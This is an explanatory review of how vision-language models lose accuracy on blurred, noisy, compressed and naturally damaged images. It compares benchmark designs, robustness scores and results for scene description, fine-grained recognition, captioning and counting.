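# Which multimodal tasks and model families degrade most under corrupted images

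## What a test with corrupted images measures

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes an image and some text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. Researchers also call these systems vision-language models (VLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). Developers test them mostly on clean, well-lit pictures, but the pictures they receive in use are often blurred, dim, grainy, heavily compressed or enlarged from something smaller. Researchers call such a change a corruption unless someone designed it to fool the model. In an adversarial image, an attacker has computed the changes to produce a wrong answer.

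Accuracy usually falls on corrupted images. How far it falls depends on the task, the model and the corruption, and how robust a model appears also depends on how the study scores its answers. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, first with clean images and then under 15 strong corruptions. On average, the corruptions lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 54.4% for InternVL3-2B, from 65.6% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 69.4% to 59.0% for Ovis2-4B. Ovis2-4B remained the most accurate and InternVL3-2B lost the least, so a reader could fairly call either one the most robust, depending on whether the score is accuracy on corrupted images or the drop from clean ones.

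### From pixels to an answer

Most current multimodal models connect a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called the projector or connector. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps formally. The model divides the image into a grid of small patches, and the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch's content. The projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and in many designs it also merges several vectors into one. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question and generates the answer.

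Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model family uses this design. Its projector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). At the patch size *VTCBench* (2025) gives for the model, one token covers about 32 by 32 pixels, so an 896-by-896-pixel image becomes 784 tokens. A printed digit 15 pixels tall fills less than a quarter of the area one token covers.

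Fine detail can disappear along this chain even when the image is clean. Before encoding, the model resizes the picture or splits it into tiles, and model families do this differently. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026) ran 26 models on images from 224 pixels to 8K and found that the number of visual tokens grew substantially with image size in the QwenVL family but changed little in the InternVL family. Two language models may therefore receive the same large photograph at very different levels of detail.

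Information can also be lost at the projector. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projector's output, and took poorly reconstructed patches as a sign of lost information. When LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, it wrongly answered "18", and several of the patches that held the answer showed high loss. Across the question-answering tests, high loss in patches that held the answer predicted where models struggled. But changes at the projector are not always harmful. In Qwen2.5-VL, the projector rearranged nearly 90% of the nearest-neighbour relations between images, yet a search for similar bird photographs worked better with its output than with its input. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that visual features also deteriorate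 later, in the middle layers of the language model, and interprets this as a trade-off for fluent text generation.

All of these losses already lower a model's score on clean images, and corruption adds to them. Piórczyński and colleagues trace the added damage to the vision encoder. When they moved each token's internal values back towards their clean values, accuracy recovered in proportion, which is good evidence that the damage passes through the visual tokens. The damage is spread across the image and differs from patch to patch, so a correction shared by all images achieved little. Even a network trained on matching clean and corrupted tokens recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Many slightly wrong tokens would probably affect a question about the general scene less than a question about a single digit, but this prediction does not follow from these measurements and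 still needs testing.

What a test measures also depends on the type of corruption. Blur removes fine edges and textures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that encoders with one fixed input resolution may lose this detail more readily than encoders that adapt to image size. It offers this as a hypothesis because the models it compares also differ in size and numerical precision.

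Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, passes image patches to its language model after only light processing. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) trained simple classifiers to name the object in an image from the model's internal vectors. For Gemma 4 12B, these classifiers were right 8.4% of the time at the language model's input and 95.5% of the time at layer 21. They reached 94.2% at the input for Qwen3-VL, which processes the image with a separate encoder first. The early layers of Gemma 4 12B therefore do much of an encoder's job. Removing fine detail from the image disturbed layer 1 about twice as much as layer 48.

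### The same questions, clean and altered

The standard way to measure the effect of corruption predates multimodal models. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The test applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the same test. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions because a classifier trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another. The result is an average over common corruptions, whereas an adversarial test measures performance under the most harmful small change found for each image.

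Corruption suites for multimodal models keep this design but have the model answer questions instead of assigning categories. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), for example, uses 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, plus seven on/off changes such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. It alters only the image, not the question or answer options, and fixes the random seed for each image so that a repeated run produces the same noise. A difference between the clean and corrupted scores therefore reflects the change to the image, apart from sampling error. On the 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, a drop of one percentage point amounts to about five questions.

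Severity describes how strongly an image is altered, which may not match how much a model's performance drops. On MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, Saxena and colleagues found that strong darkening lowered nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which displaces pixels slightly as frosted glass would, lowered them by 8.1. Darkening is a photometric corruption, which changes pixel values but leaves the pixels in place. Glass blur belongs with the resampling and geometric distortions, which move or re-interpolate pixels. Severity scales also differ between suites. Saxena and colleagues borrowed corruption types from ImageNet-C but set their own strengths, so their "high" may not match severity 5 elsewhere, and average drops from different suites are not directly comparable.

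### Scores that disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on the unaltered images. Subtracting its accuracy on the corrupted images from its clean accuracy gives the percentage points lost. Dividing the corrupted accuracy by the clean accuracy gives retention. Two reference levels help to interpret these numbers. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% with four answer options. The no-image baseline is the model's accuracy when it is given only the question.

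An invented example shows how the scores can pull apart. Models A and B answer the same four-option questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 72% | 57% |
| Points lost | 8 | 3 |
| Retention | 90% | 95% |
| Retention of accuracy above chance | 85% | 91% |

The last row gives the ratio after subtracting the 25% accuracy expected from guessing: (72 − 25) / (80 − 25) for A and (57 − 25) / (60 − 25) for B. Model A is still the better choice for getting correct answers from bad photographs, with 72% accuracy against B's 57%, although B changes less on every measure. A study can therefore make either model look more robust by reporting only accuracy on corrupted images or only the change in accuracy.

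Hendrycks and Dietterich had already met this problem with classifiers, and they defined two scores. Mean corruption error divides a classifier's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the result over the corruption types. Relative mean corruption error does the same with the increase in errors over clean images. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7. ResNet-50's relative score was 105.0, however, which means that it made fewer mistakes on corrupted images but its errors increased slightly more than AlexNet's when the images were corrupted. Some larger networks improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative score of 80.1. A rank correlation between capability and robustness, which measures how closely two orderings of models agree, can also depend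 on which kind of score is used to rank robustness.

Averages can also hide a model's worst results. Worst-case retention is retention under the single corruption and severity that lowers a model's score most. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both scored 88.4% on clean MMBench images, and their mean corruption errors were within a point of each other. But Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3 points in its worst setting and Molmo2-8B lost 33.9, so their worst-case retention was 70% and 62%. These figures are more useful than the average to someone whose software enlarges every image before the model receives it.

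### When there is little left to lose

Points lost and plain retention both count lucky guesses as performance. *ChEF*, an early evaluation framework by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), corrected for this by dividing accuracy above chance after corruption by accuracy above chance before it, as in the last row of the table. The models it tested are now outdated, and it corrupted the wording of the questions along with the images. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of corrupting images alone, but they do show how much the correction can matter.

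One of the models, Shikra, scored 45.21% on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, and 39.17% after corruption. Guessing would score 35.80%, more than the 25% expected if every question had four options. Shikra's margin over guessing fell from 9.4 points to 3.4, so it kept only 36% of that margin, although it kept 87% of its raw score.

A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose when images are corrupted, which is called a floor effect. If a model gets 30% of four-option questions right on clean images, blanking out the images should lower its accuracy by about five points. On a task where it gets 90%, the same treatment could lower it by 65. The floor may be above chance if the wording of the questions hints at some answers, which is the reason to measure a no-image baseline. A small drop from a low score on clean images therefore cannot show by itself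 whether the model coped with the corruption or never made much use of the image.

Correcting for chance becomes unstable when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance, because the formula divides by the difference between the two. Shikra's clean accuracy on ScienceQA is only 9.4 points above chance, so a one-point change in accuracy moves its result by more than ten percentage points. Kosmos-2 scored below chance on both clean images (34.60%) and corrupted ones (35.48%). The formula then divides one negative number by another and gives 26.67%, which Shi and colleagues rightly mark as meaningless.

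Ranking tasks raises the same problem, because low accuracy on corrupted images is easy to confuse with a large drop in accuracy. On corrupted images, Shikra scored 39% on ScienceQA and 52% on MMBench, but its accuracy had fallen further on MMBench, by 11 points against 6. It also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy on MMBench, 82% against 87%. If only accuracy above chance is counted, the order reverses, with 69% kept on MMBench and 36% on ScienceQA. If counting objects has the lowest score in a table of blurred images, it may already have had the lowest score on the clean images. Deciding which task degraded most therefore requires the clean accuracy of each task.

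Current models show similar reversals. Gemma-3-12B scored 85.3% on clean MMBench images and 33.0% on MMMU-Pro, where the questions have ten options and chance is 10%. Its worst single drop was 32.1 points on MMBench and 9.9 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues also counted how many of the 133 settings lowered a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean score. By that count the effect was much larger on MMMU-Pro, where 27.1% of settings passed the threshold, against 8.3% on MMBench. For Gemma-3-12B, the threshold is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 on MMMU-Pro, or about 18 questions in the MMMU-Pro sample.

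## Scene description and object recognition

A multimodal model will probably still recognise the general scene in a corrupted image after it has lost the details of the objects, much as a person can recognise a blurred street without being able to see the make of a parked car. Piórczyński and colleagues' finding that corruption spreads damage across the whole image supports this expectation. To test it, researchers need to ask a model both broad and detailed questions under the same corruptions.

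### Broad and detailed questions under the same corruptions

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark with both kinds of question. It covers 40 corruption types and 34 narrow capabilities, each set arranged in a three-level hierarchy. Some corruptions, such as blur and colour shifts, change the whole image uniformly. Others, such as occlusion, weather, compression and local warping, affect regions of the image, while noise alters each pixel separately. Every type has five severity levels. Where a setting has no natural upper limit, level 5 is the strongest at which people can still recognise the image.

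At the middle level of the hierarchy, the 34 capabilities form five groups. The table gives the average accuracy of 11 models on corrupted images:

| Group | What the questions test | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---:|
| Global context sensing | Overall atmosphere or layout of the scene | 69.4% |
| Instance and part recognition | Individual objects and their parts | 61.8% |
| Logical reasoning | Deductions, predictions and comparisons from what the image shows | 61.6% |
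| Knowledge reasoning | Inferences that need outside knowledge | 53.6% |
| Spatial perception | Position, orientation and arrangement of objects | 53.0% |

Qiu and colleagues obtained these averages on a reduced version of the benchmark with 1,700 questions, 50 per capability. They tested nine open-weight models, including LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All 11 scored highest on global context. Its lead over instance and part recognition ranged from 2.3 points for TransCore-M to 17.9 for GPT-4o.

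Global context has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, but it may have been the easiest group on clean images too, so the table doesn't show that it is least affected by corruption. Corruption lowered average accuracy across all questions by only 4.9 points, from 65.0% to 60.1%. The 16.4-point gap between global context and spatial perception is more than three times that drop, so most of it probably existed before the images were corrupted. Corruption could account for the whole 7.6-point gap between global context and instance recognition, but only if instance recognition lost far more accuracy than average.

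Qiu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-VL's performance on instance and part recognition dropped by 0.25 between the mildest and strongest blur, while spatial perception dropped by 0.17. They call this a percentage drop, so 0.25 could mean 25 points or a quarter of the accuracy under the mildest blur. Instance recognition fell further on either reading, because DeepSeek-VL was also more accurate on it than on spatial perception to begin with. Geometric transformations, which move every pixel by the same rule, had minimal influence on the model's answers about global context.

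The drop in score depended heavily on the type of corruption. Averaged over the 11 models, it was 9.9 points for blur, 8.8 for compression, 8.3 for changes to texture such as sharpening, and 7.0 for noise, all of which remove or overwrite fine detail. The drop was 5.7 points for local warping, between 1.8 and 3.5 for occlusion, weather and colour changes, and only 1.1 for uniform geometric transformations. Qiu and colleagues' "geometric" category is therefore much milder than the resampling and geometric distortions, including glass blur and elastic warping, that caused such large drops in Saxena and colleagues' tests.

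### Recognising a bird and recognising the species

Models also need more detail to name some objects than others. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3 with multiple-choice questions about uncorrupted bird photographs. The model could tell a bird from other classes of animal in 99.8% of questions, but its accuracy fell to 90.8% when it had to choose between genera, such as albatross and gull, and to 61.2% between species of the same genus.

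A detail missing from a model's answer may still be present in the vision encoder's output. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of several older models and compared the classifiers' predictions with the models' written answers. For LLaVA-NEXT-7B, a classifier identified the right dog breed from the encoder's output 90.4% of the time, but the model named it only 31.0% of the time. For everyday objects such as dogs and cars, the two figures were 97.3% and 94.1%. The encoder had captured most of the information that distinguishes the breeds, but the language model often failed to use it to name them.

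A model can look robust to corrupted images if its written answers fail to use information that its image encoder captured. Chandhok and colleagues applied seven corruptions, including noise, blur and snow, to images of everyday objects. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell by 6.0 points when they read the object from the encoder's output, but by only 2.8 points in the written answers. For InstructBLIP, the falls were 2.7 and 0.5 points. They attribute the smaller falls to the written answers never having used some of the information that the corruption destroyed. In LLaVA-NEXT, which gave the best written answers on clean images, the accuracy of those answers fell by 6.8 points, almost as much as the 7.6 points at the encoder.

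Newer models show measurable losses on fine categories. Yu and colleagues blurred photographs of aircraft or added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and tested the same recognition task in two answer formats:

| Model and format | Clean | Blur | Noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | 94.8% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, true/false | 89.6% | 71.0% | 80.4% |
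| InternVL3, multiple choice | 85.5% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| InternVL3, true/false | 86.9% | 84.0% | 83.7% |

The multiple-choice losses of 5 to 7.4 points are close to the 6.8 points that LLaVA-NEXT lost on everyday objects, but the models and corruption strengths differ too much for a proper comparison. On true/false questions, where guessing gets about half right, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 53% of its margin over guessing under blur, while InternVL3 kept 92%. In discussing misleading prompts, Yu and colleagues suggest that multiple choice helps a model because the right answer is always listed and the model can compare options, whereas a true/false question requires it to verify a single statement. This would explain Qwen2.5-VL's result but not InternVL3's, because InternVL3 lost less on true/false questions than on multiple choice.

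Yu and colleagues tested fine and general categories under the same adversarial attack, making small pixel changes computed to disturb an encoder's output as much as possible. With the EVA-CLIP encoder, accuracy on bird species fell from 89.0% to 24.9%, while accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday categories, fell from 93.1% to 50.8%. Two other encoders, CoCa and DINOv2, showed the same pattern. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures did not, falling to 73.9% on birds and 72.2% on CIFAR-100. Fine categories are therefore not necessarily more fragile, and the encoder's training seems to matter.

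Ordinary corruption may work in a similar way, though less severely. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Bao and colleagues found that the vectors from CLIP encoders become more alike as corruption increases. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and many multimodal models use its vision encoder. Differences shrink both within and between categories. Two species whose vectors were already close would then become hard to tell apart sooner than a bird and a bus.

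### Captions, short answers and multiple choice

Captions also test whether a model can still recognize the general scene in a corrupted image, because the model can choose what to mention. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared captions of around 40 words with short answers and multiple choice. It tested 20 models, all from before 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but its design is unusually close to real use. Its 33 corruptions cover the stages an image passes through between the scene and the model: poor light or movement, lens problems, sensor noise, compression, transmission errors, faulty decoding and clumsy enhancement. To get real examples of the early corruptions, the team used a camera on a robot to take a good photograph and then, immediately afterward, a spoiled one of the same scene.

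R-Bench has 495 questions in each format, and each question comes with a clean and a corrupted image, for a total of 2,970 question-answer pairs. The corruptions have three strengths. At low strength, the difference is barely noticeable. At middle strength, the meaning of the image changes noticeably, but viewers still understand it. At high strength, the damage can mislead viewers about details such as how many people are in the image.

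The models scored highest on multiple choice, lower on short answers and lowest on captions. Li and colleagues conclude that corruption is more likely to cause errors when the output is more complex. The ranking cannot support this, because the tasks' scores are on different scales. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, while a caption earns partial credit for each point it shares with a reference caption. Even human participants scored only 0.425 on captions.

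The changes between low and high strength give a different order. The last two columns are means over all 20 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Format | GPT-4o, low to high | GPT-4o's fall | All models, low to high | Mean fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice | 0.818 to 0.739 | 0.079 | 0.631 to 0.567 | 0.064 |
| Short answers | 0.718 to 0.690 | 0.029 | 0.596 to 0.583 | 0.013 |
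| Captions | 0.424 to 0.400 | 0.024 | 0.385 to 0.361 | 0.024 |

Multiple-choice scores fell most, the opposite of what the paper's conclusion would suggest. The contrast is smaller relative to starting scores, with caption scores falling about 6% and multiple-choice scores about 10%.

Even these drops are uncertain, because the models were tested on different questions at each of the three corruption strengths. Most models' multiple-choice scores are consistent with groups of 170, 161 and 164 questions, 495 in total. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.7059 at low strength is 120 correct out of 170. The high-strength group may contain harder questions. With groups this small, chance differences in difficulty between them could easily shift GPT-4o's result by four points. Averaging over 20 models does not remove the problem, since they all answered the same questions.

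Two of GPT-4o's published multiple-choice scores may be swapped. Its middle-strength score is consistent with a total of 164 questions and its high-strength score with 161, the reverse of most other models. If so, its multiple-choice drop is 0.043 instead of 0.079. Five other models have a similar mismatch. Swapping the scores for all six reduces the mean drop to 0.051, which is still larger than for the other formats.

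R-Bench's second score, relative robustness, uses the clean images. It multiplies how well the answer to the clean image matches the truth by how well the answer to the corrupted image matches the answer to the clean one. A model therefore can't earn full marks by repeating the same mistake. The score also puts captions at a disadvantage. If a model's clean caption scores 0.42, its relative robustness cannot exceed 0.42, even when corruption changes nothing. GPT-4o scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on captions, and most of the distance from 1 has little to do with corruption.

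An earlier benchmark, MMCBench, used no reference captions. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had 39 models describe images under 29 corruptions. Their main score uses CLIP to measure how well the caption of the corrupted image matches the clean image. A secondary score compares a model's captions for the clean and corrupted images. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always writes poor captions can do well on this comparison. For example, a model that wrote "a photo of a place" for every image would get a perfect score.

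The main score avoids that problem, but it still measures how well a model describes corrupted images rather than how much it degrades, because it does not subtract the model's score on clean images. On a set of difficult images, the top-ranked model, CogVLM, had an average similarity of 0.31 under light corruption and 0.28 under heavy corruption, a fall of 8%. A single similarity score for the whole caption probably drops more for a wrong scene than for a wrong detail, so a small fall does not prove that the model still described the details correctly. The score also penalizes models that avoid describing an image, which may be the better response when the image is unreadable. MiniGPT-v2 came last because it tended to do this with corrupted images.

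A caption can describe the scene correctly and still name objects that are not there, an error known as object hallucination. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counted such objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of corrupted photographs. About 28% of the captions named at least one absent object, but only about 9% of all the objects named were absent. Most of these captions could still give a reader the gist of a picture, but a reader checking whether a particular object is present would have to be much more careful.

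### When a worse image gives a better score

Many corruptions have little visible effect on accuracy for broad questions about everyday scenes. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports results on GQA, a set of questions about the objects in real photographs, their properties and their relations. The unmodified model's accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 61.3% across five corruptions at three severities. Accuracy was lowest under the strongest blur, more than four points below its level under medium blur. Changing the severity of noise or JPEG compression changed accuracy by less than three points.

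Accuracy did not fall steadily as the images got worse, and under overexposure it rose from 56.8% at severity 1 to 60.5% at severity 3. Overexposure is unlikely to make a photograph easier to understand, so differences of two or three points in these results deserve little trust. However, several R-Bench models also gave better short answers at high strength than at low strength, although the change of questions could explain this. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied controlled degradations to the same images and also found that scores sometimes improved.

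Image corruption can help a model when it removes distractions. When Chandhok and colleagues blurred everything in a photograph except the main object, LLaVA-NEXT's recognition accuracy rose from 67.5% to 74.2%. With a plain black background, it rose to 72.3%. Blurring the whole image also blurs the object, but it may still obscure a cluttered background more than a large object in front. If so, the same blur could improve performance on one task and reduce it on another that depends on small details.

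An average score can hide differences in robustness when many of the questions are too easy or too hard for corruption to affect the results. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) argues that existing tests consist largely of questions that barely distinguish between models. If every model can recognize a beach in a blurred picture, a thousand such questions will keep the average drop small even if accuracy on the others falls sharply.

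### Shape, texture and expected objects

An influential 2023 paper, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, attributes mistaking one object for another to the language model. It argues that a model given an unclear image relies more on what it has learned from text and on which objects usually appear together, so it tends to name objects that were common in its training data.

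The proposed remedy, visual contrastive decoding, needs no further training. The model processes the image twice, once as received and once with added noise. For each possible next word, the method takes the score from the received image and adds a correction:

corrected score = score + α × (score − score with the noisy image)

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of zero leaves the scores unchanged. In an invented example, a dim photograph shows a tram, but the model gives "car" a score of 2.2 and "tram" 2.0. Adding noise to the photograph lowers "car" only to 2.0, because cars are common in street scenes, but lowers "tram" to 0.5. If α is 1, the corrected scores are 2.4 for "car" and 3.5 for "tram", so the model correctly answers "tram". The correction favours words whose scores depend on what is visible in the image.

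Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that this treats all corruptions alike. They propose that corruptions act along two dimensions, shape and texture, and cause different mistakes in each. When a picture of a dog is corrupted, a model's prediction may shift towards an animal with similar texture, such as a bear, or similar shape, such as a wolf. When noise and blur occur together, both shifts can happen at once.

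Shape-Texture Dual-Path Contrastive Decoding replaces the single noisy image with two altered views: an edge drawing, which keeps the outlines but removes the texture, and a jigsaw of shuffled pieces, which keeps the texture but breaks up the shape. The method compares the original with both views and gives more weight to the comparison that seems more informative for that image. For noise, this is usually the comparison based on texture.

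The method helps, but the results support its theory only weakly. On images with two corruptions at once, Qiu and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 45.5% to 57.3%, compared with 54.3% for the older method and 55.5% for the best competitor. Most of the gain therefore did not require separate views for shape and texture. The new method beat its best competitor by only 0.6 points on occlusion and 0.3 points on compression. A decoding method can also raise accuracy on clean images, so a gain on corrupted images may not mean that it repaired the damage.

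Chandhok and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Replacing images with edge drawings, which removes texture, lowered LLaVA-NEXT's object recognition from 67.5% to 52.4%, but shuffling the pieces of the image, which disrupts shape, lowered it only to 65.2%. LLaVA-1.5 gave almost the same result. They conclude that these models depend more on texture than on shape. *SDCD* (2026) similarly describes vision encoders as treating an image somewhat like a bag of patches, so local texture can make a model confident about an object even when the overall structure does not fit.

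This would help to explain why blur is so damaging, since it removes fine texture first. But an edge drawing removes colour and background as well as texture, so the whole loss can't be attributed to texture. Colour alone has a clear effect. When Yu and colleagues shifted the colours of dogs in photographs, multiple-choice accuracy on the breed fell by 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 9.2 for InternVL3. Replacing the background with grey lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

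Models followed shape more often than texture in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), which measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different objects. Shape bias averaged 61.6% when models answered questions and 63.9% when they wrote captions, slightly above the roughly 60% of a CLIP encoder that many of them use. Models may still struggle when they have only outlines, because outlines alone contain less information.

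Models can also use the background to identify an object whose details are missing. When Chandhok and colleagues replaced objects with plain silhouettes but kept the surroundings, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 41.7%. With silhouettes on a white background, it fell to 19.4%, about 22 points lower than with the surroundings. Some correct answers about damaged objects are therefore guesses from context, and these guesses fail when an object is in an unusual place.

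The language-based explanation and the shape-texture explanation can both be right. Corruption may make several objects look plausible, and the language model may then name the most familiar one. Language can outweigh even a clear image. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint about the species to their prompts, Qwen2.5-VL's true/false accuracy on birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. Researchers could separate the two influences by comparing the wrong answers under different corruptions. Noise and blur should lead to the same common objects as wrong answers if familiarity dominates, and to different mistakes if shape and texture dominate.

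### Photographs with natural damage

Most of these results come from corruptions that software added to good images. Qiu and colleagues compared one such corruption, motion blur, with real blur while developing MLLM-IC. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. The distance between sharp photographs and photographs with real blur was 22.9. Adding artificial blur at severity 2 to the sharp photographs reduced it to 15.9. Qiu and colleagues call this a faithful approximation, which seems generous, since about two thirds of the distance remained. The check also didn't cover rain, haze or the other corruption types.

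R-Bench offers some evidence that natural damage is harder for models to handle than compression. GPT-4o scored 0.533 on images with real problems such as bad lighting, obstacles and camera shake, and 0.666 on compressed images. People also did worse on the natural group, though by a smaller margin, so part of the gap may come from that group's photographs and questions rather than the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that models have seen many compressed images in training but fewer photographs with natural damage.

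To test natural damage more widely, Qiu and colleagues built RWIC-VQA for their 2026 paper. It contains 1,153 multiple-choice questions about photographs with real noise, blur, rain, snow or haze, taken from existing public datasets for image restoration and related work. The questions cover topics including the main subject, object positions, attributes, text and actions. GPT-4o generated them from the damaged photograph and, where one existed, a clean version. People then checked every question and corrected the mistakes, which were frequent in questions about counting and relations.

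This makes RWIC-VQA a useful check on results from artificial corruptions, but it measures the loss in accuracy less reliably. Some of its photographs have no clean version, so nobody can say how many questions about them a model would have answered correctly without the rain or haze. GPT-4o also had to write the questions for these photographs from the damaged image alone. Those questions may favour things that were still visible and could miss the details that the damage had hidden.

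## Counting and spatial relations

A model usually has to find every object to answer a counting question correctly, so small losses in recognition can cause large losses in counting accuracy. As a simplified example, suppose a picture contains eight objects and a model detects each one independently with probability 0.98. It will find all eight in 85% of such pictures (0.98⁸). If blur lowers the probability to 0.90, it will find all eight only 43% of the time. A question about the relative position of two objects depends on finding only those two, so its accuracy would fall less, from 96% to 81%.

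Real errors are not independent. Blur may hide several similar objects together, and if the model always found either all eight or none, counting accuracy would fall by only 8 points. A model can also miss one object, count one that isn't there, and still give the right total. But the calculation still suggests that corruption should hurt counting more than recognition, and that larger numbers of objects should be harder to count.

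Tests on sharp images support the second prediction. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) used 3D-rendered chess scenes that varied the number of pieces and kept everything else fixed. GPT-4.1 counted correctly in 94% of scenes with one to four pieces, 75% with five to nine and 54% with 10 to 21. If the model had the same chance of missing each piece, a rate fitted to the first figure would give about 84% and 68% for the other two, so accuracy fell faster than the toy calculation predicts.

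*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that the error relative to the true count also rose steadily with the number of objects. If a model missed about the same share of objects in every picture, its relative error would stay roughly constant, so the rise suggests that each object becomes harder to detect or keep track of in a crowded picture. Striped and checkered backgrounds also made counting worse.

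### Seven older models under blur, noise and pixelation

The best-known evidence that corruption hits counting hardest comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, a broad test of safety and reliability. All the models in its corruption test date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test asks about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and applies three corruptions at severity 3 of 5: zoom blur, which smears the image outward from its centre, Gaussian noise and pixelation. The table gives GPT-4V's accuracy on the original images, followed by its accuracy on the corrupted ones:

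| Corruption | Identification | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zoom blur | 82.5% → 50.0% | 70.0% → 32.5% | 37.5% → 12.5% | 17.5% → 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.5% → 75.0% | 65.0% → 60.0% | 30.0% → 27.5% | 17.5% → 10.0% |
| Pixelation | 67.5% → 50.0% | 67.5% → 57.5% | 47.5% → 30.0% | 20.0% → 5.0% |

The clean scores differ between rows because each corruption has its own set of questions. Xu and colleagues print each clean score in brackets beside the corrupted one and describe it as the original score on the same data, so the two can be compared fairly.

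GPT-4V lost all of its counting accuracy under zoom blur, but this was its smallest loss in points, at 17.5 against 25 for spatial relations, 32.5 for identification and 37.5 for attributes. It had little counting accuracy to lose. The other six models show the same disagreement between scores. The next table averages each model's results over the three corruptions:

| Model | Identification | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting |
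|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 79.2% → 58.3% | 67.5% → 50.0% | 38.3% → 23.3% | 18.3% → 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% → 69.2% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 61.7% → 54.2% | 44.2% → 22.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.3% → 55.8% | 40.8% → 36.7% | 45.0% → 38.3% | 25.8% → 13.3% |
| LLaVA | 79.2% → 59.2% | 69.2% → 55.8% | 26.7% → 24.2% | 22.5% → 17.5% |
| CogVLM | 72.5% → 70.0% | 63.3% → 53.3% | 55.0% → 53.3% | 35.8% → 26.7% |
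| InternVL2 | 69.2% → 41.7% | 64.2% → 48.3% | 58.3% → 41.7% | 42.5% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 65.0% → 50.0% | 71.7% → 53.3% | 61.7% → 42.5% | 38.3% → 21.7% |
| Mean points lost | 16.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Retention of mean accuracy | 78% | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Counting was the most fragile task measured by the share of clean-image accuracy it kept, which was the smallest of any task in six of the seven models, all but LLaVA. Identification lost slightly more accuracy points than counting.

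Zoom blur and pixelation caused most of the loss in counting accuracy. Zoom blur lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.5% to 12.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 25.0% to zero. Pixelation lowered GPT-4o's from 45.0% to 20.0% and InternVL2's from 45.0% to 17.5%, but LLaVA's rose slightly. Noise lowered every model's accuracy by between 2.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

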